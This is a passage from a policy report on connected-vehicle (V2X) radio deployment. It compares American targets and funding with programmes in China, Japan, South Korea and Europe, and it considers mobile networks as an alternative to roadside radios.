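| Vehicles with radios for the 5.9 GHz band | 2 carmakers producing or committed | 5 models | 20 models, 6 carmakers |

The department calls these targets aspirational. They are not legally required and have no dedicated federal funding, and the department lets carmakers decide how many vehicles to equip.

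The plan sets much higher targets for road authorities than for carmakers. Two carmakers could meet the 2028 target by promising one model each. If those models together sold 200,000 cars a year, the share of American vehicles with radios would grow by less than 0.1 percentage points a year. At least 12 of the 20 models in the 2036 target would be heavy or commercial vehicles. If the other eight each sold 100,000 a year, they would make up about 5 percent of new vehicles and, after ten years, less than 3 percent of those on the road. Road authorities would meanwhile have equipped three-quarters of the nation's intersections. Carmakers may exceed their targets, but cities cannot rely on them to do so.

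Meeting the road targets would also be expensive. Laura Chace, the head of ITS America, told a Senate subcommittee that the country had over 350,000 traffic signals (Chace, 2026). If half of these are in the 75 largest metropolitan areas, the 2028 target requires about 44,000 equipped intersections there. Equipping them would cost about $0.9 to $2.3 billion, based on the ten-year costs given earlier of $20,000 to $52,000 per intersection. Cities starting from almost nothing in December 2026 would have to equip around 1,750 intersections a month to finish by the end of 2028.

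Equipping 75 percent of American traffic signals at $36,500 each would cost about $9.6 billion over ten years, which is not a large sum for national road spending. The House's 2026 transport bill would authorise $580 billion over five years, according to NACo (2026), the association of American counties. The country could afford the equipment, but a city has to decide whether its share of the money would do more good spent on roadside units, safer crossings or bridge repairs.

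### What exists now

No organisation seems to have published a current national count of working roadside units or of production models with C-V2X. The US Department of Transportation set its targets without a baseline, and its plan lists both a baseline and a way to track progress as future work. ITS America's *Future of V2X in 5.9 GHz Report* (2024) lists organisations with waivers to use C-V2X, but a waiver or licence does not prove that an organisation has installed equipment.

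The department's survey of road agencies is more informative, but it is held only about every three years, most recently in 2023. That survey found that 21 percent of state districts were developing, testing or deploying V2X. This figure would include any district with a single test intersection, so the share of equipped intersections was probably far lower.

Vehicles are just as hard to count. Cars with factory-installed radios took part in the Texas and Utah demonstrations in the summer of 2026, but USDOT does not identify the models or say whether customers can buy them. It is therefore hard to tell whether the country is close to the target of two committed carmakers. The road targets look much further away because they cover so many intersections.

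The U.S. Department of Transportation set a similar goal in 1996, when it wanted the 75 largest metropolitan areas to have integrated traffic technology within ten years, according to its 2026 review. It started its survey to track that goal and still uses it to find gaps in deployment. Widespread V2X remains a priority of the department's traffic technology office, according to the same review, so the department has kept the goal despite the change of administration since 2024.

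### The $60 million accelerator

The largest recent federal programme specifically for V2X deployment is the V2X Accelerator. In June 2024, the Federal Highway Administration awarded $60 million to projects in Arizona, Texas and Utah. Transport Topics' *DOT Safety Plan Promotes Wireless Communications on Roadways* reports that Maricopa County, Arizona, was to receive $19.6 million to connect 750 roadside units with 400 buses, emergency vehicles and freight trucks. Utah was allocated $20 million for a project that also covers Colorado and Wyoming, including parts of Interstates 25, 70 and 80. That leaves about $20 million for Texas.

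Maricopa's 750 units include virtual ones, which send messages through a network without a roadside radio. Even if all of them were physical, they would cover only about 0.2 percent of the country's traffic signals. Spending the whole $60 million on roadside units at $20,000 each would equip 3,000 intersections, about 7 percent of the estimated number needed for the 2028 target.

The programme could still be useful if it shows other states how to choose, install and test equipment. Starting with buses, ambulances and freight fleets also avoids much of the wait for private cars to carry radios. But progress has been slow. Two years after the awards, Texas and Utah were still demonstrating that their systems were ready for the next phase.

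Other federal grants bring the total higher. The 2024 plan counts about $200 million in active grant-funded projects with V2X elements, although some of that money pays for other technology. Chace told senators that successful projects often fail to grow beyond the pilot stage, partly because they lack long-term funding. Delaware, for example, used a 2023 federal grant to demonstrate V2X equipment and is ready to deploy it more widely if it can find the money.

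### The 2026 transport bill

Congress had a chance to provide steadier funding in 2026, when the main federal law on road spending was due to expire. A House committee drafted a replacement for 2027 to 2031, the BUILD America 250 Act, whose main highway provisions refer to "digital infrastructure", a broader term than V2X. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's summary of the bill, *ANS to H.R. 8870, BUILD America 250 Act*, describes two changes that would let states spend more of their existing federal money on such technology. One applies to the main road safety fund and the other to a fund for reducing congestion and air pollution.

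Chace testified that traffic technology already qualifies for most federal highway funds, but states hesitate to choose it over physical roadworks when money is limited. The bill would not change that choice much, because a state that spent more on roadside units would still have less for everything else.

The bill would also keep SMART and ATTAIN, two grant programmes that have paid for V2X projects. NACTO's *BUILD America 250 proposes more of the same for federal transportation funding* puts SMART's funding at up to $500 million. V2X would compete for that money with other projects, such as zero-emission delivery zones and better use of kerb space. In a letter to the committee, ITS America (2026) welcomed both programmes but asked for more investment specifically in technology, so that agencies could plan ahead.

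A smaller provision would let states use one of their main federal grants for backup power for traffic management systems, which could help during power cuts. The backup power might include batteries like those in Santa Rosa and San Rafael.

As of early December 2026, Congress has not passed the bill. The committee approved it 62 to 2 in May (AMPO, *The BUILD America 250 Act Legislative Guide*, 2026). In June, the Senate was still writing its own version (Roll Call, *‘Time’s a-ticking’ on highway bill, senators acknowledge*, 2026). After the November elections, Davis wrote that the full House had never debated the bill and was unlikely to do so before the new Congress (*Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, 2026). Davis's organisation opposes the bill and wants to start again, but the Democrat due to lead the committee from January wants to base a new bill on it.

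Congress has extended the existing programmes only until 11 December (Obando, 2026, *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11*). In *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, Trapnell (2026) says the most likely outcome is another temporary extension of federal funding, perhaps until February or March. Short extensions work better for projects already under way than for new roadside units, which need about ten years of maintenance.

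### How much of the delay came from regulation?

The clearest regulatory delay lasted a little over four years, from the FCC's decision against DSRC in 2020 until the C-V2X rules took effect in February 2025. During that time, federal rules made DSRC a bad investment and C-V2X unavailable without a waiver. Counted from the FCC's proposal in 2019, the delay was about five years, less than a fifth of the time since 1999.

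If the FCC had left the band alone, DSRC would probably still have spread slowly. If carmakers had kept their promise and put all 5 million devices in cars, about 2 percent of vehicles would have had radios by 2025. With radios spread at random, V2V would have worked in about 0.04 percent of encounters between two cars. Road authorities would have had little reason to install roadside units for so few drivers.

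NHTSA's failure to finish its rule probably made a bigger difference, because the rule could have put radios in more than a quarter of vehicles by 2025. Some engineers consider those radios, which would have used DSRC, inferior to C-V2X, but an older radio in tens of millions of cars would have been more useful than a newer one in very few. A final rule would also have made it much harder for the FCC to abandon DSRC. Whether this counts as a regulatory delay depends partly on the definition. The government allowed carmakers to install radios before 2020, but it failed to solve a problem that they had little reason to solve on their own.

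Even with that rule, roadside equipment would have lagged behind, because the rule covered only vehicles and cities would still have needed money, trained staff and accurate intersection maps. In the survey of road and transit agencies described earlier, more agencies named limited funding as a barrier than named uncertainty about the technology. By 2026, there would probably have been many more equipped cars, working roadside units on some busy roads, and long stretches of road without any.

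Carmakers now have final rules, a reserved band and an approved type of radio. They also had all three between 2010 and 2019, with more than twice as much spectrum, but few deployed the technology. Certainty about the rules was not enough then, and carmakers now also know that the FCC can change them.

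## What happened where governments or carmakers moved first?

Governments in China, Japan and South Korea moved first, as did a carmaker in Europe, while the United States has spent more than two decades waiting for someone to do so.

| | Who moved first | Who paid | Radio | What resulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Central and city governments | Mainly cities and their investment companies | C-V2X | Over 11,000 roadside units, about 2 million cars |
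| Japan | Police and road authorities | The state for beacons, drivers for receivers | Infrared, FM and toll radio, later a separate radio at intersections | Tens of millions of receivers for traffic news, few equipped intersections |
| South Korea | National government | National government | DSRC, then C-V2X | Pilot projects |
| Europe | Volkswagen | Volkswagen and its customers, public road operators | ITS-G5 | 2,300 roadside units by 2021, perhaps a million cars |

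Automated vehicles still make little use of this equipment. In all four places, most roadside messages go to a screen in front of a human driver or to a vehicle in a trial.

### China's 20 pilot cities

China calls its approach vehicle-road-cloud integration. Cameras, radars and lidars at an intersection detect road users, and computers beside the road or in a city data centre combine the detections. Cars receive the results by direct C-V2X or over the mobile network. In July 2024, the government named 20 pilot cities, including Beijing, Shanghai and Chongqing. Yicai's *China Rolls Out Vehicle-Road-Cloud Integration Trials Across 20 Cities* reports that the industry ministry wanted the cities to build fast, reliable cloud systems and develop a common way of testing them. The ministry also wanted a business model that would share the gains among state-owned platform companies, carmakers, network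 operators and technology companies.

The pilot built on years of work. China already had 17 national test bases, seven pilot zones for connected vehicles and 16 cities in an earlier pilot, according to EHangzhou (2024), the city of Hangzhou's website. Yicai's *China Is Working on Vehicle-Road-Cloud Integration Plan Likely to Cost USD376 Billion* gives an industry estimate of 2.7 trillion yuan for the long-term plan, which aims to equip more than 5.4 million km of road. That is about 500,000 yuan ($70,000) per km.

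### Checking the 11,000 units

TechInsights' *China C-V2X* (2026), an industry analysis, counts over 11,000 roadside units in China and puts vehicle penetration at around 4 percent in 2025. 范 (2026), in *未来车辆将被强制安装C-V2X？*, a Chinese business news report, also gives over 11,000 units for early 2026. These figures fit the official count of more than 8,700 in mid-2024, which means about four-fifths of the units were already in place when the government chose the 20 cities.

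A much larger official figure covers devices of all kinds. 郭 (2026), in *工信部：深入推进“车路云一体化”生产准入和通行试点*, reports from an industry ministry briefing that the pilot cities had installed more than 60,000 of them. 南京市政府's *南京市“车路云一体化”建设三年规划*, the city of Nanjing's three-year plan, shows how the two counts can differ. Nanjing had over 1,600 devices, of which 456 were roadside units and the rest included cameras and lidars.

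TechInsights also says the 20 cities have full-area coverage, which seems overstated. Nanjing's plan lists only 154 equipped intersections. In October 2026, Li Keqiang, chief scientist of the national centre for connected vehicles, said that roadside equipment covered about 32,000 km of road nationwide, according to 东方财富网's *“车路云一体化”产业链初成 比亚迪、小米、丰田等22家车企入局* (2026). This is about 0.6 percent of the 5.4 million km. The 32,000 km probably includes roads beyond the range of any roadside unit, because 11,000 units would cover only about 13,000 km if each stood at a four-way intersection and reached 300 metres along every road.

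### Four percent of new cars

The 4 percent is a share of new cars, not of all cars on the road. The 2025 and 2026 figures below cover new passenger cars with factory-fitted C-V2X as standard. They come from the research firm GGAI, as reported by 范 and by 环球网's *从高频词到热度下降 V2X遭遇阶段性阵痛?*. The 2024 figure comes from a market report sold by GII Korea.

| Period | New cars with C-V2X | Share of new cars |
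|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 500,000 | 2.21% |
| January–November 2025 | 662,300 | 3.20% |
| January–June 2026 | 344,000 | 4.03% |

IT之家's *中国信通院：截至8月，国内约1500万辆乘用车具备NOA功能* (2026) cites a government research academy's figure that about 2 million passenger cars on the road had C-V2X units in August 2026, compared with 16 million that had 5G. This fits the sales figures, which add up to roughly 1.7 million since the start of 2024. 公安部交通管理局's *2026年上半年全国机动车达4.76亿辆* (2026) gives the traffic police's count of 371 million cars, trucks and buses in China, so passenger cars with C-V2X make up only about 0.5 percent of the total.

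The share of new cars with C-V2X rose in the first half of 2026 because total car sales fell faster than deliveries of equipped cars. Carmakers delivered about 57,300 equipped cars a month, down from about 60,200 in the first eleven months of 2025, while total monthly sales fell from about 1.9 million to 1.4 million. Some of this decline may be seasonal. Equipped deliveries were still 14 percent higher than in the first half of 2025, but growth had been about 60 percent in the first eleven months of 2025.

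GSMA's *Outlook on China 5G Automotive Application* (2025) gives a very different figure, a C-V2X penetration rate of over 80 percent in 2024. That figure probably includes ordinary mobile connections. The industry association 5GAA, in its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), uses C-V2X for both direct communication and communication over mobile networks. Under that definition, a car with a 4G modem for maps and music could count even if it could not receive a message directly from a signal pole.

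### Why Chinese carmakers held back

China had settled on C-V2X as its radio standard, and its government was already building roadside equipment. But the national standards for C-V2X were recommendations, so carmakers didn't have to install it. An executive at a C-V2X supplier told 范 that some carmakers thought the radio would sell fewer cars than a visible feature such as a large screen. He also said that fitting it had become very cheap, though his company benefits if carmakers believe him.

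Cameras and lidars work on nearly every road, whereas smart roads were concentrated in a few pilot areas, such as Yizhuang in Beijing and Jiading in Shanghai, according to an industry insider quoted by 环球网. Onboard sensors also became much cheaper. The average price of a lidar from Hesai, a large Chinese manufacturer, fell from 82,000 yuan in 2020 to 3,900 yuan ($540) in 2024. In the first eleven months of 2025, carmakers sold 3.13 million cars that could steer and follow a route through city streets under a driver's supervision, almost five times as many as they sold with C-V2X.

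Joint ventures between Chinese and foreign carmakers accounted for 77.5 percent of the cars equipped with C-V2X in that period. Chinese brands were developing driver assistance faster but seldom fitted C-V2X. A representative of the carmaker Xpeng said that onboard systems could get a car only 97 percent of the way to full automation, and that V2X might provide the other 3 percent, but that nobody could guarantee when.

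Roadside data was often not good enough for automated driving either. For *2025车路云一体化年终总结*, 拾元 (2025) interviewed ten managers and researchers from the pilot programme. Yao Danya of Tsinghua University said the data was not yet accurate, reliable or stable enough to control vehicles directly. One Chinese standard requires position errors of no more than 0.5 metres and detection of at least 99 percent of road users, but bad weather and poor installation can keep the data from meeting it. Even 99 percent is far below the 99.997 percent a car would need, in the earlier parked-van example, to rely safely on a message that the road was empty.

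Maintenance is another weakness. Beijing had equipped 301 intersections in a 60 square km area, which also supplied the *DAIR-V2X* recordings. The city's technology bureau (北京市经济和信息化局) wrote in its proposal for a maintenance standard, *车路云一体化路侧智能基础设施 第5部分：运维管理规范*, that a separate system managed each type of device and that staff mostly repaired faults after they happened. A carmaker that wants to use the data for braking needs to know about a fault such as a dirty lens before its cars reach the intersection.

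### What the cities got for their money

Governments and city investment companies paid for most of the pilots, with little private capital. Wu Junxian, who runs Shanghai's vehicle data company, told 拾元 that operating a medium-sized pilot costs tens of millions of yuan a year, and that carmakers were reluctant to subscribe. Some cities had slowed or paused their projects.

A rough calculation shows why subscriptions are hard to sell. According to the ministry, the 20 cities serve over 100,000 vehicles, or about 5,000 per city. If a city spends 30 million yuan a year on operation, that comes to 6,000 yuan ($840) per vehicle served. If the city had 3 million cars and all of them used the service, the cost would be 10 yuan per car.

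Wuxi, a city west of Shanghai, also uses its equipment to manage traffic, which does not require radios in cars. The head of the company that built the system says it covers 5,000 km of road and connects all of the city's 4,000-odd signalised intersections to central control. He credits it with increasing traffic capacity at peak times by 17 percent and reducing congestion on the main roads by 12 minutes. These are the builder's own figures, and better signal timing alone could explain them, without any messages to cars. Such benefits could still give a city a reason to build the system when only one vehicle in 200 can receive its broadcasts.

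Shanghai has connected more than 400 intersections and signed commercial contracts with two companies, whose services cover over 100,000 vehicles. In Beijing, 15 carmakers joined tests of two in-car functions that use roadside data. Automatic emergency braking avoided the obstacle every time, though this means little without the number of attempts. With speed advice for green lights, test cars passed about 50 percent more intersections without stopping.

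Such functions will take longer to reach most production cars. In July 2025, an industry alliance aimed to have at least one production model using roadside data for driving by the end of 2026, according to 环球网's *车路云一体化功能场景路线图年内发布*. By October 2026, 22 carmakers had joined the programme and were testing 21 models, including the BYD Han, Xiaomi YU7 and Toyota RAV4. But Li expected only apps and dashboard functions in 2026, with links to driving systems planned for 2027.

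The alliance also wanted more than half of new cars to have 5G or 4G-based V2X by the end of 2026. Only 4 percent of new cars had direct C-V2X in the first half of the year. Counting every car with a 5G modem would raise the share, but these made up 27 percent of new cars in the first eleven months of 2025.

### What new rules and ratings could change

In July 2026, China's transport ministry published a draft national standard that would require direct C-V2X in all new commercial coaches, trucks and tractor-trailers, starting 25 months after the standard took effect. Even if it took effect in January 2027, the requirement would not begin until February 2029. According to an anonymous industry source quoted by 范, the authorities have also begun work on a mandatory standard for fitting C-V2X to vehicles more generally.

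*Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) records that a separate standard for safety warnings by direct radio reached the approval stage in November 2026. The standard describes how such a warning system should work but does not require carmakers to install one. The guide also lists new technical standards for roadside computers from February 2027, which could make equipment from different suppliers easier to compare.

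Safety ratings may affect passenger cars sooner. China's crash-test programme, C-NCAP, is tightening its three existing C-V2X tests for 2027 and adding three more. It is also raising the required share of active-safety points from 70 to 80 percent, which will make it harder for carmakers to skip the C-V2X points. But five of the six tests involve other vehicles, such as one that has crashed ahead or one crossing from behind an obstacle. Only the traffic-light test clearly needs information from road infrastructure. A carmaker could therefore earn most of the C-V2X points with a radio that made little use of roadside messages.

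TechInsights expects about 25 percent of new vehicles in China to have C-V2X by 2030 if the government tightens its requirements. A less optimistic market report from GII Korea puts the share at a little over 8 percent by 2028. About 21 million new vehicles are registered in China each year, equal to 5.7 percent of those in use. Even if the share of new vehicles with C-V2X rose steadily from 4 percent in 2026 to 25 percent in 2030, only 4 to 5 percent of all vehicles would have it by the end of 2030. Requiring it in every new vehicle would work much faster, as in the American example.

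The government also seems to have become more selective about where to install roadside equipment. The industry ministry's five-year communications plan, published in August 2026, calls for C-V2X, depending on local conditions, at places such as city intersections and motorway ramps, where a view from the roadside is most useful.

### Japan started with traffic news

Japan's first nationwide system, the Vehicle Information and Communication System (VICS), required much less of the car. It began in the Tokyo area in 1996 and sent news of congestion, accidents and closed roads to navigation units. Police infrared beacons served ordinary roads, radio beacons served expressways, and FM radio stations broadcast traffic data alongside their normal programmes. Drivers bought a receiver, usually as part of a navigation unit, and paid no subscription.

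The FM broadcasts largely solved the coverage problem. A single transmitter can reach much of a prefecture, so even the first buyer could receive traffic news over a wide area without waiting for beacons on every road. The receiver also worked even if no other cars had one. In the adoption model, this is like starting with coverage close to 100 percent and an equipment rate of zero. Over the next two decades, manufacturers shipped tens of millions of receivers.

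Japan's electronic tolling, which began in 2001, was useful to its first drivers, as E-ZPass was in the United States. Japan later built ETC 2.0 on the same kind of short-range radio. About 1,600 roadside antennas on expressways send congestion and hazard information to cars, which can report their routes and speeds back. The government also offered drivers with ETC 2.0 units toll discounts on some roads, so they could save money even when there was no congestion or hazard.

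ITS Connect, which Toyota introduced in 2015, is closer to the systems in China and the United States. Its radios let cars exchange messages with each other and with equipped intersections. A car can warn its driver if they seem not to have noticed a red light or are about to turn across the path of an oncoming vehicle. The radios' 760 MHz signals bend around buildings better than the 5.9 GHz signals used elsewhere.

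Toyota sold ITS Connect as an option for less than ¥30,000, or about $250 at the time. By 2018 it had sold just over 100,000 equipped cars, about 0.1 percent of the vehicles in Japan, and few intersections had the matching equipment. The price was similar to the American forecast for a factory-fitted radio, so cost alone probably does not explain the slow start.

The contrast between these systems supports the idea that Japan succeeded where drivers got something useful from the start. VICS and ITS Connect had many of the same potential buyers, and some of the same authorities and companies worked on both. But VICS also benefited from being part of a navigation unit that drivers already wanted, and navigation was especially helpful in Japanese cities, where many streets have no names. Tolling offered drivers discounts and a way to avoid queues. These cases show that early usefulness can be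 enough for wide adoption, but not how much of the success it caused.

A system that people adopt quickly may still be of little help to automated vehicles. Japan's VICS updates its traffic data about every five minutes, during which a car at 50 km/h travels more than 4 km. That is fast enough for choosing a route but too slow for predicting a green light or detecting a pedestrian. The automated truck trials on the Shin-Tomei Expressway needed additional roadside sensors, even though Japanese expressways already had antennas for tolls and traffic information.

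Japanese carmakers are still pursuing vehicle-road systems. Nissan, Subaru and Toyota showed theirs at a trade show in October 2026, Chiang reports. Future systems may need another radio, because Japan is now working on standards for C-V2X, according to 范. An ITS Connect radio cannot receive C-V2X messages, so drivers who bought ITS Connect would not benefit from new C-V2X roadside units.

### South Korea's choice of radio

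South Korea began pilot projects with V2X in 2014 and was once considered a leader in the field. In 2019 it put 50 billion won, roughly $40 million, into large demonstrations. *지능형 교통체계 혁신 '골든타임'…5G 승부수 삼아야* (정, 2026) describes how a dispute between two ministries then set the work back. The science ministry wanted the 4G version of C-V2X, while the transport ministry insisted on WAVE, a form of DSRC. It took about two years to settle on C-V2X. By then the government had cut the demonstrations back sharply, and the full national project never went ahead.

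Each ministry had a reasonable case. DSRC was the more mature technology, and road authorities had already used it in pilots. C-V2X had a clearer path to later mobile standards and growing support abroad. But as in the United States, the uncertainty gave road authorities and carmakers a reason to wait.

South Korea is a clearer example than the United States of a dispute over standards stopping a programme that already had public funding, because American deployment was slow for other reasons too. But the South Korean case does not show that an earlier decision would have put many equipped cars on the road. China chose C-V2X early and kept to it, yet only about 0.5 percent of its vehicles have the direct version.

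In 2026, the science ministry began moving to 5G-V2X. An industry expert quoted by 정 complained that the 4G version has a delay of 60 to 65 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 0.9 metres. That delay is about a fifth of the 300 milliseconds that the American guide allows for signal messages, so a signal countdown would gain little from 5G.

Faster radios are easier to justify for sharing detailed sensor data, which needs more capacity than the 4G radios in *CooperScene* could provide. But South Korea would also have to install and maintain the cameras and lidars that produce such data. Without them, a faster radio at an intersection would mostly send the same signal timings as a slower one.

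No country has fully commercialised 5G-V2X, and if South Korea takes years to finish the rules, buyers will again have good reason to wait. South Korea could use roadside units with both 4G and 5G radios for a fixed number of years, or keep basic warnings on 4G and use 5G only for sensor data. Switching now is at least cheaper than switching after a successful rollout, because the country has few equipped cars.

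### Volkswagen goes first in Europe

In late 2019, Volkswagen launched the eighth-generation Golf with a direct V2X radio as standard in Europe. The car used ITS-G5, Europe's version of DSRC, to warn its driver of hazards up to about 800 metres away, such as a broken-down vehicle, the end of a traffic jam or roadworks. Volkswagen paid for the radio up front and had to recover the cost through the car's price.

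The first buyers benefited very little from one another's equipment. If Volkswagen sold 300,000 Golfs in a year, they would make up only about 0.1 percent of the roughly 250 million cars in the European Union, so about one in a thousand random encounters would be with another equipped car. Under the simple adoption model, Volkswagen should therefore have waited.

ABI Research's *V2X Key Takeaways and Future Developments* (2021) suggests why a large carmaker might go first anyway. Volkswagen could push Europe towards its preferred radio standard by fitting that radio to popular models. It later added the same radio to electric models such as the ID.3 and ID.4. A smaller carmaker would have less influence, and ABI Research thought that even Audi lacked the scale to do this alone.

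### The failed 2019 rule

Volkswagen made its choice during a dispute over that standard. In March 2019, the European Commission adopted a rule that would have made ITS-G5 the basis for direct V2X, with mobile networks for messages over longer distances. The rule would not have required carmakers to install V2X equipment, but any they did install would have had to meet common specifications. A review clause allowed newer technologies to be added later.

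Supporters wanted radios that would work together from the start. Opponents, including 5GAA, argued that the rule would favour Wi-Fi technology just as C-V2X was becoming available. The European Parliament let the rule pass in April, but member states blocked it in July. The Golf, whose radio the rule would have backed, went on sale a few months later.

Europe let different technologies use the same frequencies. ABI Research described sharing a channel like this as "on the verge of impossible". Carmakers and others asked for a separate part of the band for each technology, but the EU declined in 2021. At the end of that year, Volkswagen was still the only carmaker to have launched V2X in Europe. The neutral policy kept both options open, but it also let other companies wait to see which would win.

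### C-Roads and the European roadside

Road operators and governments coordinate through C-Roads, a partly EU-funded platform that began in 2016. Its main purpose is to make messages consistent, so that a car can interpret a roadworks warning in Austria the same way as one in Germany. Consistency matters more in Europe than in a single large country because a driver may cross several national networks in one day.

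ABI Research counted 2,300 working roadside units in Europe in December 2021, about a fifth of China's total in early 2026. Motorway operators put some of their radios on the trailers that warn traffic of roadworks. This uses limited coverage well, because the crew takes the radio to the hazard. It also means nobody has to report the exact location separately, as long as the trailer is in the right place and its radio is on.

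City traffic lights require more local work, and some countries have avoided using roadside radios for them. Dutch authorities, for example, send signal data over mobile networks. A Volkswagen Golf with ITS-G5 radio may therefore receive a warning directly from a roadworks trailer but no countdown at the next traffic light.

No single published total makes European and Chinese cars easy to compare, but sales shares allow a rough estimate. ABI Research's *New Vehicle Shipments with V2X by Technology* (2025) says C-V2X rose from 57 percent of onboard units shipped in 2022 to 82 percent in 2025, as China overtook Europe. If the Chinese cars counted by GGAI made up nearly all of that 82 percent, around 160,000 DSRC units shipped worldwide in 2025, mostly in Europe. Six years at that rate would put about a million cars on the road, or 0.4 percent of the EU's total. Europe's real number could easily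 be twice as high if the two firms count differently, but it would still be less than 1 percent.

### European ratings and the next radio

Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, has given carmakers another reason to consider V2X. In 2021, ABI Research expected ratings to include it from 2025, and 정 reports that Europe now uses V2X in its new-car assessments. The effect depends on how many points V2X brings and whether carmakers can earn them more cheaply another way. If a rating gives points for a timely hazard warning regardless of how the car receives it, a carmaker may use the mobile modem that new European cars already have for emergency calls. This would improve warnings but add few direct radios.

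EU policy still favours continuity and compatibility between old and new systems, according to TechInsights' *Recent Government Proposals and Requirements Highlight Challenges to V2X Adoption* (2026). This protects people who have already bought equipped cars and road operators that have installed ITS-G5. But 范 reports that Audi, BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen have chosen C-V2X as their next technology. If Volkswagen switches completely, its new cars will be unable to exchange direct messages with its old ones.

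Europe could require a transition period with both radios. ABI Research estimated in 2021 that a second radio chip added about $15 to a roadside unit's cost, but that supporting both radios in cars would be much more expensive. Roadside units with both radios could serve old and new cars, but V2V warnings between old and new cars would work only near a roadside unit that relayed them.

India plans to require C-V2X in all new motor vehicles, including motorcycles, from October 2028, according to 范. TechInsights describes India's strategy as focused on cost and mobile technology, and warns that conflicting European and Indian policies will make equipment more complicated and reduce savings from mass production. But unlike the four earlier programmes, India's plan would test whether requiring radios in every new vehicle can put enough of them on the road to make roadside units worthwhile.

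### What the adoption model explains

The adoption model explains China's low equipment rate quite well. Cities invested heavily in thousands of roadside units, but these changed little for the average Chinese driver because they cover only about 0.6 percent of the road network. Even if the equipped roads carried ten times as much traffic per kilometer as the average road, only about 6 percent of driving would be covered, compared with the 20 percent at which the onboard unit in the earlier example paid for itself.

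VICS spread because FM broadcasts gave its first buyers wide coverage immediately. ITS Connect needed equipment at each intersection and in other cars, and it did not spread. A similar dependence could explain South Korea's delay, because authorities lose little by waiting when few cars can use their equipment.

The model does not explain why Volkswagen went first, since it leaves out the benefit of influencing a future standard. It also does not explain why South Korea's ministries took two years to agree, or why China's central and city governments built so much infrastructure for so few equipped cars. The Chinese governments also wanted better traffic control and a stronger domestic industry, and those benefits do not depend entirely on how many cars have radios.

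It is harder to explain why joint ventures, rather than Chinese brands, fitted most of the radios. Both sell cars for the same roads, so coverage cannot be the reason. A radio may add less to a car that already has strong driver assistance, or joint ventures may have cared more about rating points. Sales figures alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

The model's most important omission is what a useful service needs beyond a radio at each end. About 2 million Chinese cars have C-V2X, but the ministry reports only a little over 100,000 vehicles served in the 20 pilot cities. The comparison is rough because some equipped cars rarely visit those cities and others may be missing from the count. Carmakers also do not plan to connect roadside data to production driving systems until 2027. Before carmakers can use the data for braking or steering, cities will have to show that it is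 accurate, even in bad weather, and that someone will repair the equipment when it fails.

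## Can mobile networks and better road markings do the job instead?

Far more cars can receive messages over a mobile network than by direct V2X. In China, for example, about eight times as many passenger cars have 5G as have C-V2X. Cameras that detect lane markings are also common. Lane keeping assist uses such a camera to help keep the car in its lane, and the share of new American vehicles that have it rose from 1.4 percent for model year 2015 to 86.3 percent for 2023, according to figures cited in *Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026). A road authority that sends its messages to phones, or paints better lines, does not have to wait for carmakers to install V2X radios.

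### From the road authority to the car

Suppose a crew closes the left lane of a motorway. A worker enters the closure on a phone, or a warning trailer with a satellite receiver reports its own position. The road authority's server adds the closure to a data feed. A navigation company reads the feed, matches the closure to its map and sends a warning to approaching phones and cars.

The mobile network causes only part of the delay. *Latency Analysis of Vehicle-to-Pedestrian C-V2X Communications at Urban Street Intersections* (2022) divides this part into the radio link up to the mast, the trip through the operator's network, processing, and the radio link down to the vehicle. Direct V2X needs only one radio link.

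*End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) reports delays measured on commercial networks, though for remote driving, in which the car sends video to an operator who sends steering commands back. The table compares these delays with those reported earlier for Modena and Ulm.

| Connection | Typical delay | Distance travelled at 50 km/h |
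|---|---|---|
| Direct radio, Modena | 1–4 ms | Less than 0.1 m |
| Specially tuned mobile network, Ulm | 10–20 ms | 0.1–0.3 m |
| Commercial 5G, camera to operator's screen | 190 ms | 2.6 m |
| Commercial 4G, camera to operator's screen | 202 ms | 2.8 m |
| Commercial 5G, video and control together | 498 ms | 6.9 m |
| Commercial 4G, video and control together | 516 ms | 7.2 m |

The remote-driving delays include time to process video and move the controls, so a short warning should arrive faster. 5G was hardly faster than 4G because both used the same core network. The server's location may matter more than whether the radio is 4G or 5G. *End-to-End V2X Latency Modeling and Analysis in 5G Networks* (2022) estimates that the delay limits for demanding uses such as cooperative lane changes would be difficult to meet with distant cloud servers, and that servers closer to the mast would reduce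 the delay. The Ulm project had such a server, but an operator would have to install and maintain them in many places.

Network speed doesn't make much difference for roadworks warnings. An app that checks the feed once a minute will request a new closure, on average, 30 seconds after it is posted. If the crew forgets to report the closure for an hour, a faster network won't shorten that delay.

### How quickly does the information go stale?

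| Information | How soon a delay matters | Connection that is fast enough |
|---|---|---|
| Roadworks or a closed lane | Minutes | Ordinary mobile network |
| Stopped emergency vehicle | Several seconds | Ordinary mobile network |
| Signal countdown | About a second | Usually an ordinary mobile network |
| Pedestrian stepping out | A few tenths of a second | Direct radio or a server near the road |

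A signal countdown can arrive half a second late and still be correct if it gives the clock time of the next change. Delay matters when an actuated signal changes its timing, but a yellow light usually lasts at least three seconds, so most drivers and automated cars would still have time to respond.

A warning about a pedestrian has no such margin. In the earlier example, a car at 50 km/h needed about 20 metres to stop. If the warning arrives half a second later, the car needs about 27 metres, and a child running at 3 metres per second will be 1.5 metres further into the road.

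### Digital roadworks data

American road authorities used to publish roadworks data in many different formats, or not at all. The U.S. Department of Transportation therefore helped develop the Work Zone Data Exchange (WZDx), a common format that any navigation company or carmaker can read. A WZDx feed gives the location and dates of the work. It can also list which lanes are closed, say whether workers are present, and mark a position or time as verified or only planned.

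That last field matters because crews often change their plans. If rain cancels three of ten planned closures and nobody updates the feed, three of the ten warnings will be false. A common format makes it easier to share these errors as well as accurate information. An automated car can safely use an unverified closure report to choose another route or slow down early, but it still has to detect the cones with its own sensors.

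Some states send the same kind of information directly to trucks. In *The Need for Speed*, her 2026 Senate testimony, Chace says Texas and North Carolina are equipping rural interstates to warn truck drivers in their cabs about roadworks, bad weather and incidents.

### Traffic lights without roadside radios

The Dutch programme Talking Traffic connects traffic lights to phones and navigation systems. In *Gebruikersdag*, a talk to road authorities and companies, Westerman (2018) says the programme aims for a national rollout instead of more pilots, partly to prepare for automated driving. According to IO+, road authorities replace their old controllers with ones that can send and receive data, and a shared platform distributes the data.

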